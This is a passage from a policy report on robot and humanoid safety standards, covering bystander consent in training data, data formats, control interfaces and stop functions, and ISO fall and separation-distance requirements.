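Even a format with better fields would not help much if nobody untrained was near the robot when the data was recorded. In *工业具身智能操作数据的采集、处理与可信共享*, 韦莎, 费思琪 and colleagues (2026) found that public datasets come mostly from laboratories and simulations and differ systematically from factory conditions, including in process safety. Training grounds have realistic shelves and kitchens, but the people in them are mostly operators who know how the robot moves.

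### Consent and missing bystanders

Under SAIAS's draft on quality, a dataset fails if its owner can't provide privacy consent records or show that the work followed the relevant laws and ethical rules. The draft treats personal information about children aged 14 or under as sensitive. These rules are much easier to apply at a training ground, where operators can sign a form before work starts, than in a shopping mall, where hundreds of people may pass a robot in an hour.

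A strict consent rule therefore gives companies an incentive to delete data that could improve safety. If a robot nearly hits a child in a mall, safety engineers would want the recording, but the company may not have the parents' consent. Deleting the recording protects the child's privacy and keeps the dataset eligible for sale, but it also removes an example that could help prevent a future accident.

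Masking is a reasonable compromise. In its later list, Beijing asks one supplier to obscure faces and private areas, which still leaves a person's position and movement visible. Masking faces loses some useful information, since a robot could use the direction of someone's gaze to judge whether they had noticed it. A standard could require developers to replace each face with a few numbers that record the direction of the head, and to keep the person's approximate height so that models can distinguish children from adults.

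An international standard probably can't settle when consent is necessary, because privacy laws differ between countries. It could still require developers to state whether they removed bystanders from a dataset. If they had, a buyer would know not to treat the absence of people in the data as evidence that the robot is safe around them.

### The formats that researchers already use

Open X-Embodiment uses RLDS, a format from Google researchers that stores an episode as a series of steps, each with an observation, an action and a reward. The reward is a number that usually shows whether the robot completed the task. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face, has another popular format, which stores joint data in tables and camera images in ordinary video files.

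The Shanghai drafters worked with both formats instead of trying to replace them. Their sample description file closely follows version 2.0 of LeRobot's layout, and an annex shows how to convert data to RLDS. It was sensible to keep these layouts in the annexes as examples. Hugging Face has since released version 3.0, which packs many episodes into each file, so a standard that required version 2.0 would already be out of date.

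A program can easily convert data between two formats when both have a place for the same information. In one system that Liu and colleagues cite, automation cut the time for one stage of turning raw recordings into a dataset from 926 seconds to 26, although the whole process became only about six times faster. In its March list, Beijing asks for format conversion to come with a dataset from different kinds of robot, as if it were a normal part of the purchase.

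Some conversions lose information. The RLDS example in SAIAS's draft format describes a gripper with a single value, open or closed, but each hand in the sample humanoid dataset has six joints. A developer who used the example unchanged would lose the position of every finger. RLDS can store the extra joints, but the developer has to add them.

Information that nobody recorded is expensive to collect later. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from autonomous driving of about $180 for an hour of real-world data, compared with $2.20 for an hour of simulation. At the higher rate, recording as many hours as AgiBot World contains would cost about $540,000, though the cost for humanoids may be quite different. Developers could simulate near misses without endangering anyone, but they would need to know how children behave around robots, and real recordings are the best source for that.

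The researchers' formats will probably prevail for the files themselves, because developers already have software for them and their maintainers can change them without an international ballot. *全球视角下具身智能高质量数据集政策法规与标准研究* (张博钧, 冯志芳 et al., 2026) describes the United States as relying on leading companies to shape its technology, and China as relying more on planning and standards. In robot data, however, the Chinese drafters have so far built on formats that came from companies.

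ISO 26264-1 is more likely to be adopted as the description that accompanies a dataset, because a developer could attach an ISO passport to LeRobot files without changing them. Few developers are likely to fill one in voluntarily, so adoption depends largely on whether buyers and public training grounds require it. Chinese cities that fund data collection could require passports soon after the standard is published, or earlier if they adopt a similar national standard.

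Popular datasets may spread their own assumptions in the meantime. The Beijing humanoid centre told Zhang that users had downloaded its open dataset, RoboMIND, over 20 million times, twice the total a month earlier. Automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, so the number of users is surely much smaller. Still, developers who build on the dataset get only the information that the centre chose to record. LeRobot lets developers add their own fields, and one for the distance to the nearest person would take little work to define. The training grounds would need to fill it in as they record, because they can't reliably recover the distance later if the cameras were facing away from the person.

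## Standards for interfaces and control systems

A robot's interfaces are the agreed ways in which its parts, its programs and outside services connect and exchange information. They affect who can command the robot, who can stop it, and whether other programs can read its sensors. A training ground needs that sensor access to record how far a robot was from the nearest person.

### The layers of a robot

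Suppose a hospital buys a humanoid from one company and better hands from another. Each hand has to bolt onto the wrist, run on the arm's voltage and respond to messages such as "bend the index finger by 10 degrees". Yin Chengxin of the TC08 secretariat told 杨 that parts makers urgently need common mechanical and electrical interfaces to produce at scale. Hands and motors are the lowest of several layers that have to fit together.

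| Layer | What has to match | Who mostly decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, joints and hands | Bolts, plugs, voltages and movement commands | Each robot maker and its suppliers |
| Middleware | How programs on the robot exchange messages | The ROS 2 community, and robot makers through their development kits |
| AI models | The form of the images going in and the movements coming out | Model developers, many of whom use Nvidia's tools |
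| Fleet control | How robots report their positions, share routes and use lifts | Fleet software companies and some open-source projects |
| Cloud services | Accounts, permissions, updates and remote computing | The robot maker or its cloud supplier |

The best-known middleware is the Robot Operating System, now in version 2 (ROS 2). It lets one program publish camera images, for example, and any other program subscribe to them, regardless of who made the camera. ROS 2 is free and maintained by an open-source community. Sony AI used it for Ace, a robot that beat a professional table tennis player, according to *ROS News for the Week of June 22nd, 2026* (2026). ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) notes that FANUC, a Japanese company that has made industrial robots for decades, has released a driver that connects its machines to ROS 2.

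A development kit is the set of commands and readings that a manufacturer opens to outside programmers. It might let them set a walking direction but not control individual joints. AgiBot's and Unitree's kits matter most among humanoids because the two companies shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). A programmer with time to support only two makes would probably choose theirs. Unitree's kit uses the same messaging technology as ROS 2, so a ROS 2 program can receive its messages fairly easily, although the programmer still has to learn what each number means.

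Nvidia's Isaac platform is a looser de facto standard that many developers use to train their robot models. China has alternatives. In March 2025, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center launched a platform meant to run several robots from one "brain", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *First in World! A 'Robot Brain' Capable of Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025). In the cloud layer, Huawei is developing humanoids with the robot maker Yijiahe, using the approach from its partnership with the carmaker Seres, according to Li's *Huawei Brings ‘Seres Model’ to Embodied AI With Yijiahe Partnership* (2026).

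### The cloud, the edge and the robot

Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile are drafting an architecture in the ITU focus group that divides a robot's computing among three places, which 赵 and colleagues call the "super-brain", the "brain" and the "cerebellum". The super-brain is in the cloud and reasons about the whole situation. The brain plans tasks on a computer close to the robot (the "edge"). The cerebellum is on the robot and controls movement in real time.

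Under the draft architecture, if a woman asks her robot for tea, cloud servers would process her request, a computer in or near her home would plan the trip to the kitchen, and the robot's own computer would move its legs and hands. This lets a robot use larger models than its battery could support. The architecture also suits the companies drafting it, because it relies on fibre connections into individual rooms, and China Mobile hopes to turn its experience of installing them in China into a global solution.

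Operators elsewhere have similar interests. In July, another ITU study group accepted a proposal from South Korea's SK Telecom for a five-layer architecture for producing and exchanging robot training data, according to BTW Media. The ITU's Recommendation on embodied AI, F.748.66, already gives the example of a shop whose robots depend on cloud, edge and device computing.

China's national standards recommend an interval of one millisecond between commands to a joint, which helps show which decisions have to be made on the robot. At an exhibition in 2025, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE advertised a private 5G network that let several robots sense, plan and move together in under 10 milliseconds. Even if the network is that fast outside an exhibition, a joint may need ten commands during one such exchange, and it would miss 500 during a half-second interruption. The robot therefore has to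 control its own balance, as the draft architecture assumes.

It is less obvious which computer should detect a child in the robot's path. If the edge computer recognises people and plans routes around them, a robot that loses its connection to that computer may stay upright but be unable to distinguish a child from a chair.

Zhao and colleagues promise methods to keep the control link stable in difficult network conditions. A safety standard would also have to specify what the robot does when the link fails anyway. A robot usually detects the failure with a timer, and switches to a fallback behaviour if it receives no signal for a set period. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot travels 5 centimetres before it reacts if the timer is set to a tenth of a second, and a metre if it is set to two seconds. But the shorter timer will stop the robot whenever the Wi-Fi drops out briefly, and staff who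 have to restart it ten times a day will want to lengthen the timer.

The right fallback depends on which link has failed. If the woman's home loses its internet connection but the edge computer still works, the robot can probably finish bringing the tea. If the robot loses the edge computer too, it could put the cup down, stand still or carry on using a stored map. Standing still is reasonable in the middle of a living room but much worse in a doorway during a fire. The draft is due to cover homes and education, so it will also have to address a robot that loses its connection in a classroom.

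### Who can stop, command and watch a robot

A stop button on a robot's back can work without any network, but one in a phone app may send its signal through the manufacturer's cloud, and then it fails if the connection does. If an architecture doesn't specify where the stop function sits, each manufacturer can choose, and an app is cheaper than a button. F.748.66 groups its technical requirements under perception, decision-making, execution, interaction and learning, and none of these five headings is specifically about safety or stopping.

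Stopping is more complicated for groups of robots. If four robots are carrying a heavy table and someone stops one of them, the other three may pull the table out of its hands. The group needs a shared stop command, and each robot needs a way to detect that a partner has stopped. UBTECH's ITU document on control interfaces for groups of robots could specify both. China Mobile is editing a related framework for robots that work together. SESEC's *List of Committee Member MIIT TC HumanoidEmbodied AI* (2026) shows that one of the framework's editors, Cheng Baoping, also sits on TC08. He spoke on the committee's safety panel in July and is well placed to carry safety ideas between the committee and the framework.

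People near a group of robots also need to know what each emergency stop button controls. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council, whose advice ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore reproduce, recommends briefing workers on whether each button acts on a zone, a subsystem or the full system. Employers should also display this information at the button.

Safe behaviour that depends on a network would be least reliable where networks are poor. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* notes that dependence on the cloud limits robots in rural and underserved regions, often where people need them most. Controlling a robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset was said to need about 100 megabits per second. A care home with a slower connection might still buy the robot, and the remote operator would not always be able to see what it was doing.

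One solution is for a simple program on the robot to check every outside command against fixed limits, such as a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, and refuse any that exceed them, no matter who sent the command. This check would keep working without a connection, but it would need its own access to the sensors and would sometimes block harmless movements. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore suggest a related division of work for factories, in which conventional industrial controllers carry out an AI model's decisions.

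A robot's owner, its manufacturer, a repair company and a remote operator may all want to send it commands. According to the white paper, remote access to robots and their logs is common but arranged ad hoc. It proposes standard tiers of access, which would let a technician read a motor's temperature without being able to walk the robot around someone's home. Updates need similar limits because a faulty one can reach thousands of robots overnight. The white paper recommends checking a robot's behaviour again after an update, whereas safety assurance now typically ends when the robot enters service.

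China's proposed cryptography standard should help robots verify who sent a command, and an ITU study group is working on security requirements for embodied AI. But a robot that can confirm a command came from its manufacturer still needs a rule about whether the manufacturer may send it. Foreign buyers will especially care about this rule because the United States has cited security flaws in its case against Chinese robots.

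A hospital or insurer may also want to use another firm's software to monitor the robot for danger. The software would need data on the robot's speed, joint forces and distance from people, and on whether a person was controlling it. If the development kit reports only "working" or "fault", the software is of little use. The MassRobotics interoperability standard, from an American robotics association, lets mobile robots from different makers report their position and status in a common form. Monitoring software could use this data to detect a robot in the wrong corridor, but not one gripping a patient too hard. Manufacturers may resist sharing detailed joint data because rivals could learn from it. A standard could limit the software to a few safety readings and let it send only a stop command.

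### Open source as a route to a standard

Xie Shaofeng, the head of both TC08 and the OpenAtom Foundation, hopes that developing standards and open-source code together will reduce the variety of interfaces. He described the process in a speech at the World Robot Conference on August 21, which Wu's *开源加快人形机器人与具身智能产业高质量发展* (2026) covered. Developers write and improve shared code, and once it is mature, the committee turns it into a standard. More companies then use it, and the problems they run into guide the next version of the code.

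Xie's case for this is mainly economic. Companies solve the same basic problems separately, and their incompatible products are expensive. High prices keep sales low, which in turn keeps prices high. He wants a common operating system, control system, communication protocol and data foundation. In June, OpenAtom and 88 other organisations began building an open-source community for humanoids under MIIT's guidance.

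China already has several projects that could supply the code. AGIROS, an operating system, has more than 1,200 developers and works with over 20 kinds of robot. M-Robots builds on OpenHarmony, the open-source counterpart of Huawei's operating system. RoboFusion covers connections from physical plugs to communication protocols, and OpenLoong aims for middleware, operating systems and chips that China controls itself. These projects overlap, so Xie will have to unify some of them before he can offer other countries a single system.

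Unlike WAPI's secret algorithm, open code is available for anyone to inspect, and a committee can test it before writing the standard. If developers abroad adopt the code, Chinese delegates could also tell ISO that engineers in many countries already use it. That argument helped IEEE defeat WAPI.

Open code doesn't give everyone equal control, however. A foreign company can copy the code and correct a dangerous stop command in its own version, but its robots may then deviate from the standard until the project's maintainers accept the correction and TC08 adopts it. Xie leads both the foundation and the committee, which should make it easier to keep the code and the standard consistent but leaves fewer independent people to object.

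Chinese developers have other routes abroad. In August, a Shenzhen research institute placed its robot software, AIRSEAI, with the Linux Foundation in San Francisco. The software is meant to run on many kinds of hardware "without vendor lock-in", according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026). The ITU may be a slower route. In July, its focus group had no documents planned in either its interfaces or its open source working group, and UBTECH's project belonged to the connectivity group.

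### How cheap is it to switch?

Perhaps none of this will lock anyone in, because programmers can write adapters that translate between interfaces. If five robot makers and four fleet-control systems all use different interfaces, connecting each maker's robots to each system takes 20 adapters. With a common format, it takes nine, one for each maker and each system. Open-RMF, an open-source system that coordinates different makers' robots and their use of lifts and doors, works roughly like this. FANUC's driver and AGIROS's support for 20 kinds of robot are also evidence that developers find adapters worth writing.

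ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore are less optimistic in a white paper that draws partly on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. They write that successful trials frequently stall before full use because vendors have bespoke interfaces and buyers can't test a claim that a product is "interoperable". Engineers also have to redo the connections to lifts and doors for each building. The white paper includes no estimate of what these problems cost, and ASTM sells standards, so it has a reason to emphasize the problems caused by lacking them.

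Few figures have been published on the cost of switching, but the move from ROS 1 to ROS 2 shows how long a migration can take. The first full release of ROS 2 came in December 2017, and support for the last version of ROS 1 ended in May 2025. The two overlapped for more than seven years, even though both were free, the same community ran them, and a bridge program passed messages between them. Some of that time was spent finishing ROS 2, so the overlap overstates the work of converting any one robot.

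Adapters work better at some layers than at others. A delay of 5 milliseconds hardly matters to a program that plans routes for a fleet, but a joint that receives a command every millisecond would miss five of them. Safety is harder still, because a correctly translated command can produce a dangerous result. A hospital's control system might send every robot a "stop" that cuts the motors, which is fine for a wheeled cart but could make a humanoid fall on a patient. The hospital therefore has to test the stop with every new type of robot, even if the adapter was quick to write.

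An adapter does not help if a robot accepts commands only from its manufacturer's server. The ITU report mentions a children's robot called "Boxy" that stopped working when its company shut down. The name is probably a mistake for Moxie, whose maker, Embodied, announced its closure in December 2024. A free program, OpenMoxie, later allowed owners to run the robot from a home computer, so even this kind of lock-in can be reversed. But writing that program required people who knew the robot's software, and the owner of a full-sized humanoid would also have to trust the developers of a similar program with the robot's safety limits.

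## Safety requirements and tests for robots that can fall

Robot safety standards have long relied on the fact that most machines become harmless when they lose power. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, combines a risk assessment, stop functions that very rarely fail, limits on contact force, and a minimum distance between robot and person. Many of these protections do not work as intended if the robot can fall on someone when its motors switch off.

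### How ISO 10218 protects people from a robot arm

ISO published the current edition in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares this edition with the 2011 one and finds that it replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the risk depends on the whole job. For example, the same arm may be safe to work beside when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a knife.

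An integrator starts with a risk assessment, listing the tasks people will do near the robot, how each could hurt them, and how likely and serious the injury would be. The 2011 edition listed 10 basic tasks, and the 2025 edition lists 22, from commissioning to disposal. The assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard to free a jammed part.

Many of the resulting precautions depend on a stop function, so the standard sets a minimum reliability for each stop function. Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a to level e. Level d, which the 2011 edition generally required, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Siemens, describe one of the company's conventional emergency stops in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The button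 signals a safety controller, which opens two switches called contactors, either of which can cut the motors' power by itself. Siemens calculated that this system would fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours.

If a robot may touch people, the integrator also has to measure contact forces and pressures. ISO 10218 gives limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds, with separate values for clamping and for brief impacts. These limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the new edition of ISO 10218 absorbed. The annex that contains them is formally only for information, but the main text refers to it, so integrators will probably treat the limits as binding.

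The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that the permitted speed of an impact depends on the effective mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part. A simple calculation treats the body as a spring, which gives a peak force of F = v√(mk), where v is the speed, m the combined effective mass and k the stiffness. Suppose a robot part with an effective mass of 20 kilograms hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. The combined mass is 1/(1/20 + 1/40), or 13.3 kilograms, so each metre per second adds about 577 newtons to the peak force. If the limit is 280 newtons, the part may move at no more than about 0.49 metres per second.

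### The separation distance for a walking person

A faster robot has to stop before anyone reaches it. The formula for the necessary distance is in a binding annex of ISO 10218, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) explains each term. With the two measurement errors combined into Z, it is:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

The person walks towards the robot at speed vₕ throughout the robot's reaction time Tᵣ and stopping time Tₛ. The robot continues at speed vᵣ while it reacts, then travels another Sₛ while it brakes. C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and Z allows for errors in locating the person and the robot.

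*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual value in machinery standards. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes another 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.2 metres before it brakes. C and Z together add 0.33 metres, so the required distance is 1.12 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 metres.

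The required distance depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to move. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, a small UR5 arm needs only 0.35 metres, partly because the person is assumed to approach at 0.8 metres per second. A child running at 3 metres per second towards the robot in the first example would cover 2.1 metres before the robot stopped, and the required distance would be 2.88 metres.

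Robots can also get worse at stopping. Heat, a heavy load, wear, a slippery floor or a dirty sensor can each change the distance a robot needs to keep from people. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore recalculates that distance from measurements taken during operation. In its example, a person 2.0 metres away is far enough from the robot by the original calculation but about 0.86 metres too close by the updated one.

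### Cutting the power to a 1.7-metre humanoid

Suppose the robot in the example is a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, and the stop cuts its power. It may fall towards the person and reach as far across the floor as it is tall. A rigid pole of that length, starting five degrees from vertical, takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the ground, and the person keeps walking during that time.

| Part of the distance | Robot that brakes | Humanoid that topples |
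|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 m |
| Robot's movement before it reacts | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Braking or falling | 0.25 m | 1.70 m |
| Sensor and measurement allowances | 0.33 m | 0.33 m |
| Total | 1.90 m | 4.47 m |

Even someone standing still 1.90 metres away would be in danger. The robot would move 0.2 metres and its fall would cover another 1.7 metres, so its head would land at the person's feet, and an outstretched arm would reach further.

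A rigid pole is a pessimistic model because a humanoid's knees and hips tend to fold when its motors lose power. But a robot that loses power while walking also has forward momentum, which can carry it farther. A committee would need measurements of real falls to choose a sensible distance.

Contact limits don't solve the problem either. If the humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and falls rigidly, the effective mass at its head is about 20 kilograms. Its head is moving at about 3.8 metres per second when it has dropped to 1.2 metres, around the height of an adult's chest. The spring formula then gives a contact force of about 2,200 newtons, nearly eight times the 280-newton limit.

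Falls also seem to be fairly common among reported hazards. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types, and falls onto a person were the most common, with 18. Strikes by an arm or torso accounted for 15 and swinging legs for 10. These counts suggest that a standard needs to cover moving limbs as well as falls, though they don't show how often a humanoid falls per hour of use.

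### Stopping with the power on

The alternative is to keep the motors running and have the robot stop on its feet. Ding and colleagues built such a system for a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side, detects anyone who enters. A certified safety controller then sends a stop command by radio, and the robot's own balance software brings it to a standstill.

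The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the stop command. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole process at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres. Their total seems to include only the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, although the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before treating the connection as lost. Using the longer delay raises the worst case to about 1.27 seconds and the distance walked to 2.04 metres.

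They also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out even frequent failures. A robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12.

The outcome also depends on when the command arrives. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step has to put its foot down first, because freezing at once could make it fall. Other makers' figures suggest that the braking distance in the earlier example is optimistic. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of the RBQ, a legged robot, to assume a braking distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. The RBQ may also stop or cut its own motor power when its battery is low.

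Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain and safety controller with established methods, but not the balance software, which is proprietary and runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established how often it fails dangerously. They call this the "fail-passive gap" because the robot stays safe only while its software, sensors and motors keep working.

Existing rules on emergency stops make the problem harder. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing halt to category 1, but a robot that needs power to stay standing seems closer to category 2. A humanoid that sat or knelt before switching off could meet category 1, but it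 would take longer to become safe.

### ISO 25785-1 and the places it leaves out

ISO's working group on dynamically stable robots is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill a gap in existing standards. MTA explained the gap to its members in 2025, when the group's proposal was open for comment in Britain. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

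Novanta, which takes part in the group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft that had gone to national bodies for comment. DIN also lists a planned European version.

The draft applies to robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that need active control to stay balanced. But it covers them only in an "industrial environment", which it defines as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. The first international standard written for robots that can fall would therefore not cover most humanoids, which go to other settings, or the public shows at which robots struck children.

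ISO 25785-1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would not cover a humanoid that a worker steers to record training data, even though that robot can fall just as hard as one that steers itself. The draft doesn't address hazards from extreme climates or freezers, so a frozen-food warehouse would have to assess those separately. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into workplaces.

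ISO does not publish the detailed requirements of a committee draft, but engineers have discussed the main difficulties elsewhere. They include whether to accept standing under power as a safe state, what evidence of its reliability to require, and how close people may come to the robot. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the robotics executive Melonie Wise points out that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while a humanoid's main value is that it can "go out and touch things". A humanoid could not hand anyone a box if the standard required 4.47 metres of separation. To allow handovers, the standard would have to accept some risk of a fall or require the robot to sit, kneel or hold on to something first.

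### Robots in homes, shops and public places

Other ISO texts cover robots outside the scope of ISO 25785-1. A wheeled robot that can stand without power comes under a different standard from a legged one, even if both have the same arms and do the same job.

| Robot and setting | ISO text | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
| Legged humanoid in a warehouse | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
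| Wheeled robot in a warehouse that stands without power | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Service robot in a home or shop | Revision of ISO 13482 | Final draft |
| Requirements common to industrial and service robots | ISO 25874 | Second working draft |

The revised ISO 13482 will replace the 2014 edition. According to ISO, it covers service robots in personal and commercial use, accounts for physical contact with people, and includes more on the reliability of safety functions. It would probably apply to a humanoid that greets shoppers. It is unclear from ISO's summary how the standard applies to a robot that needs power to stay upright.

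The revision has been slow. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, shows that the final draft was registered in July 2025, but ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. According to the same entry, the 2024 draft contained no requirements for service robots in road traffic or for carrying people. If that hasn't changed, a robot that lifts a patient out of bed will need additional rules.

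ISO 25874 assumes the broadest range of users. ISO's summary describes service robots as usable by people of "any age or ability", which includes toddlers and people with dementia. However, the standard excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it may be most useful for new machines that fit neither. It is also a general "type B" standard, so a "type C" standard for a particular machine, such as ISO 25785-1, takes precedence where the two conflict.

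### The IEEE framework and American standards

The United States and Canada planned to adopt the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434, according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*. The American and international requirements for industrial arms are therefore largely the same. American organisations have done more independent work on humanoids.

An IEEE study group of over 60 people published its framework for humanoid standards in September 2025. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) describes the framework's three subjects. Classification would sort robots by their abilities, behaviour and use. Stability would cover ways to measure balance and what a robot does when it falls. Human interaction would include shared tasks, behaviour that people can understand, and training for users.

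Much of the debate was about how to classify humanoids. The group's leader, Aaron Prather of ASTM International, argues against doing so by appearance. A small robot with a face and a large one without could then have different requirements because of the face, not because the large one would hurt someone more if it fell. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he calls for classes based on physical capability, behaviour, setting and exposure to risk. He also points out that the main risk in a warehouse is mechanical, while emotional trust and physical contact matter in elder care.

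Prather calls stability the top safety concern for humanoids. He proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the American measurement institute NIST lead work on how to measure stability, while ISO, ANSI and similar bodies lead work on how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. This division would give American organisations a strong influence on the test even if ISO chose the pass mark. If the test used a steady push on a flat floor, for example, manufacturers would optimise for that, and meeting ISO's pass mark would be little evidence that a robot could stay upright when a child ran into its legs.

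Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months to finish, or until between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies could not deploy humanoids in volume until 2027 at the earliest, because without the standards the robots could not work safely around people. Companies didn't wait for the standards, and many of the humanoids they shipped in 2026 went to public places.

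A separate group, HRI4Humanoids, is working on social behaviour. In its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, it asks experts about distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gestures, voice and timing. These subjects overlap with physical safety. For example, a robot that stands a metre away to talk may seem polite but is close enough to fall on the listener.

### Behaviour that changes after the sale

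Manufacturers can replace a robot's AI model long after a laboratory has tested the robot. ISO 10218 partly addresses this by requiring integrators to protect safety settings from unauthorised changes and to generate checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, so it changes if someone raises the maximum speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second. But a new model could make the robot swing its arms more widely without changing any safety setting, so the checksum would stay the same.

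American workplace guidance is based on an older kind of robot. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes industrial robots that follow preprogrammed paths and warns that even slight differences are hard to predict and could be dangerous. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may take a noticeably different path each time it picks up a cup.

ISO's summaries of 25785-1, the revised 13482 and 25874 don't mention learning or updates. The full drafts may include requirements for them, but learned control evidently doesn't define the standards' scope.

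On a robot arm, engineers can largely separate the AI model from the safety system. The model chooses the movements, while a certified controller enforces fixed limits and can cut the power. The manufacturer can then replace the model without proving again that the stop works. A humanoid relies on its balance software to stop, so changing that software changes the safety function. An update to how the robot lifts boxes could also affect stopping, because a heavy box shifts the robot's centre of gravity.

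Ding and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. The network could prevent some falls, but its prediction is only a probability, and it is itself a learned system whose reliability someone would have to establish. Continuously measuring stopping distance could also show that an update had made the robot worse, but only after the robot had begun working around people.

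A standard could require manufacturers to repeat the stop and fall tests whenever an update affects movement or balance, and could sensibly exempt changes to the robot's voice. This rule would be difficult to apply when one model handles both conversation and movement, because a manufacturer might describe an update as a language improvement when it also changes how the robot walks.

### What the tests measure

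By February 2026, CESI had released the first version of its Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Benchmark (EIBench). SESEC reports the release but doesn't describe the tasks or scoring. The name suggests that EIBench tests what an embodied AI system can do, and there is no public sign that it measures falls or contact with people.

China's capability grades are also mainly for comparing performance. The draft guideline that Xinhua summarised in August calls for common methods of grading humanoids and requirements for their abilities in "structured and semi-structured" industrial settings. MIIT's own grading standard followed in November. Zhou describes a proposed standard for appliance factories that would set indicators for how well a humanoid does its work there. The AI committee's planned standard on the trustworthiness of embodied AI may be more relevant to safety, but no text is available.

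Western test methods are stronger on physical contact. ISO 10218 includes a procedure for measuring force and pressure with instruments whose springs and padding imitate parts of the human body. The procedure tests the worst contact the integrator expects during the robot's work, so it doesn't show what happens when a whole humanoid falls. The IEEE framework calls for tests of balance and falling, but the study group did not write them.

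A high capability score is weak evidence of safety. A robot that balances well should fall less often, and one that recognises objects well is more likely to notice a child. But customers may give a more capable robot heavier loads and let it work closer to people. *Physical AI* warns that "task success alone does not establish safety", and that engineers have to assess the complete robot in its working conditions.

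Benchmarks also rarely run long enough to find uncommon failures. A robot that stops without falling 99.9% of the time has an excellent score, but if it stops 50 times a day, it will fall about once every 20 days. To show with the usual 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, a company relying on testing alone would need about three million hours of testing without one. That would take a thousand robots working eight hours a day just over a year.

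China could gather this much experience sooner than other countries. If the 28,000 robots that had identity codes by June all worked eight hours a day, they would reach three million hours in about two weeks. But they are spread across more than 200 models, and many surely work much less. The hours would count only if someone recorded every fall, and a manufacturer that changed its balance software would have to start counting again.

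### Safety assumptions compared

The table includes China's proposed mandatory standards, most of which have no published text yet. The American column includes work by IEEE, which has members worldwide.

| Subject | China | ISO | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Expects people nearby, with a recommended walking limit of 0.5 m/s | ISO 10218 and 25785-1 exclude the public; ISO 13482 covers service robots | R15.06 follows ISO 10218; the IEEE framework includes public spaces |
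| Falls | Mechanical safety standard proposed; no text available | ISO 25785-1 covers industrial sites; detailed text not public | IEEE framework calls for stability and fall tests; no finished test |
| Learned control | Trustworthiness standard in drafting; no text available | ISO 10218 protects safety settings; summaries of newer drafts don't mention learning | OSHA manual describes preprogrammed paths; no dedicated text available |
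| Emotional effects | Proposed limits on emotional companionship and an off switch; full text not available | Summaries don't mention them | Prather lists emotional influence as a gap; no requirements yet |
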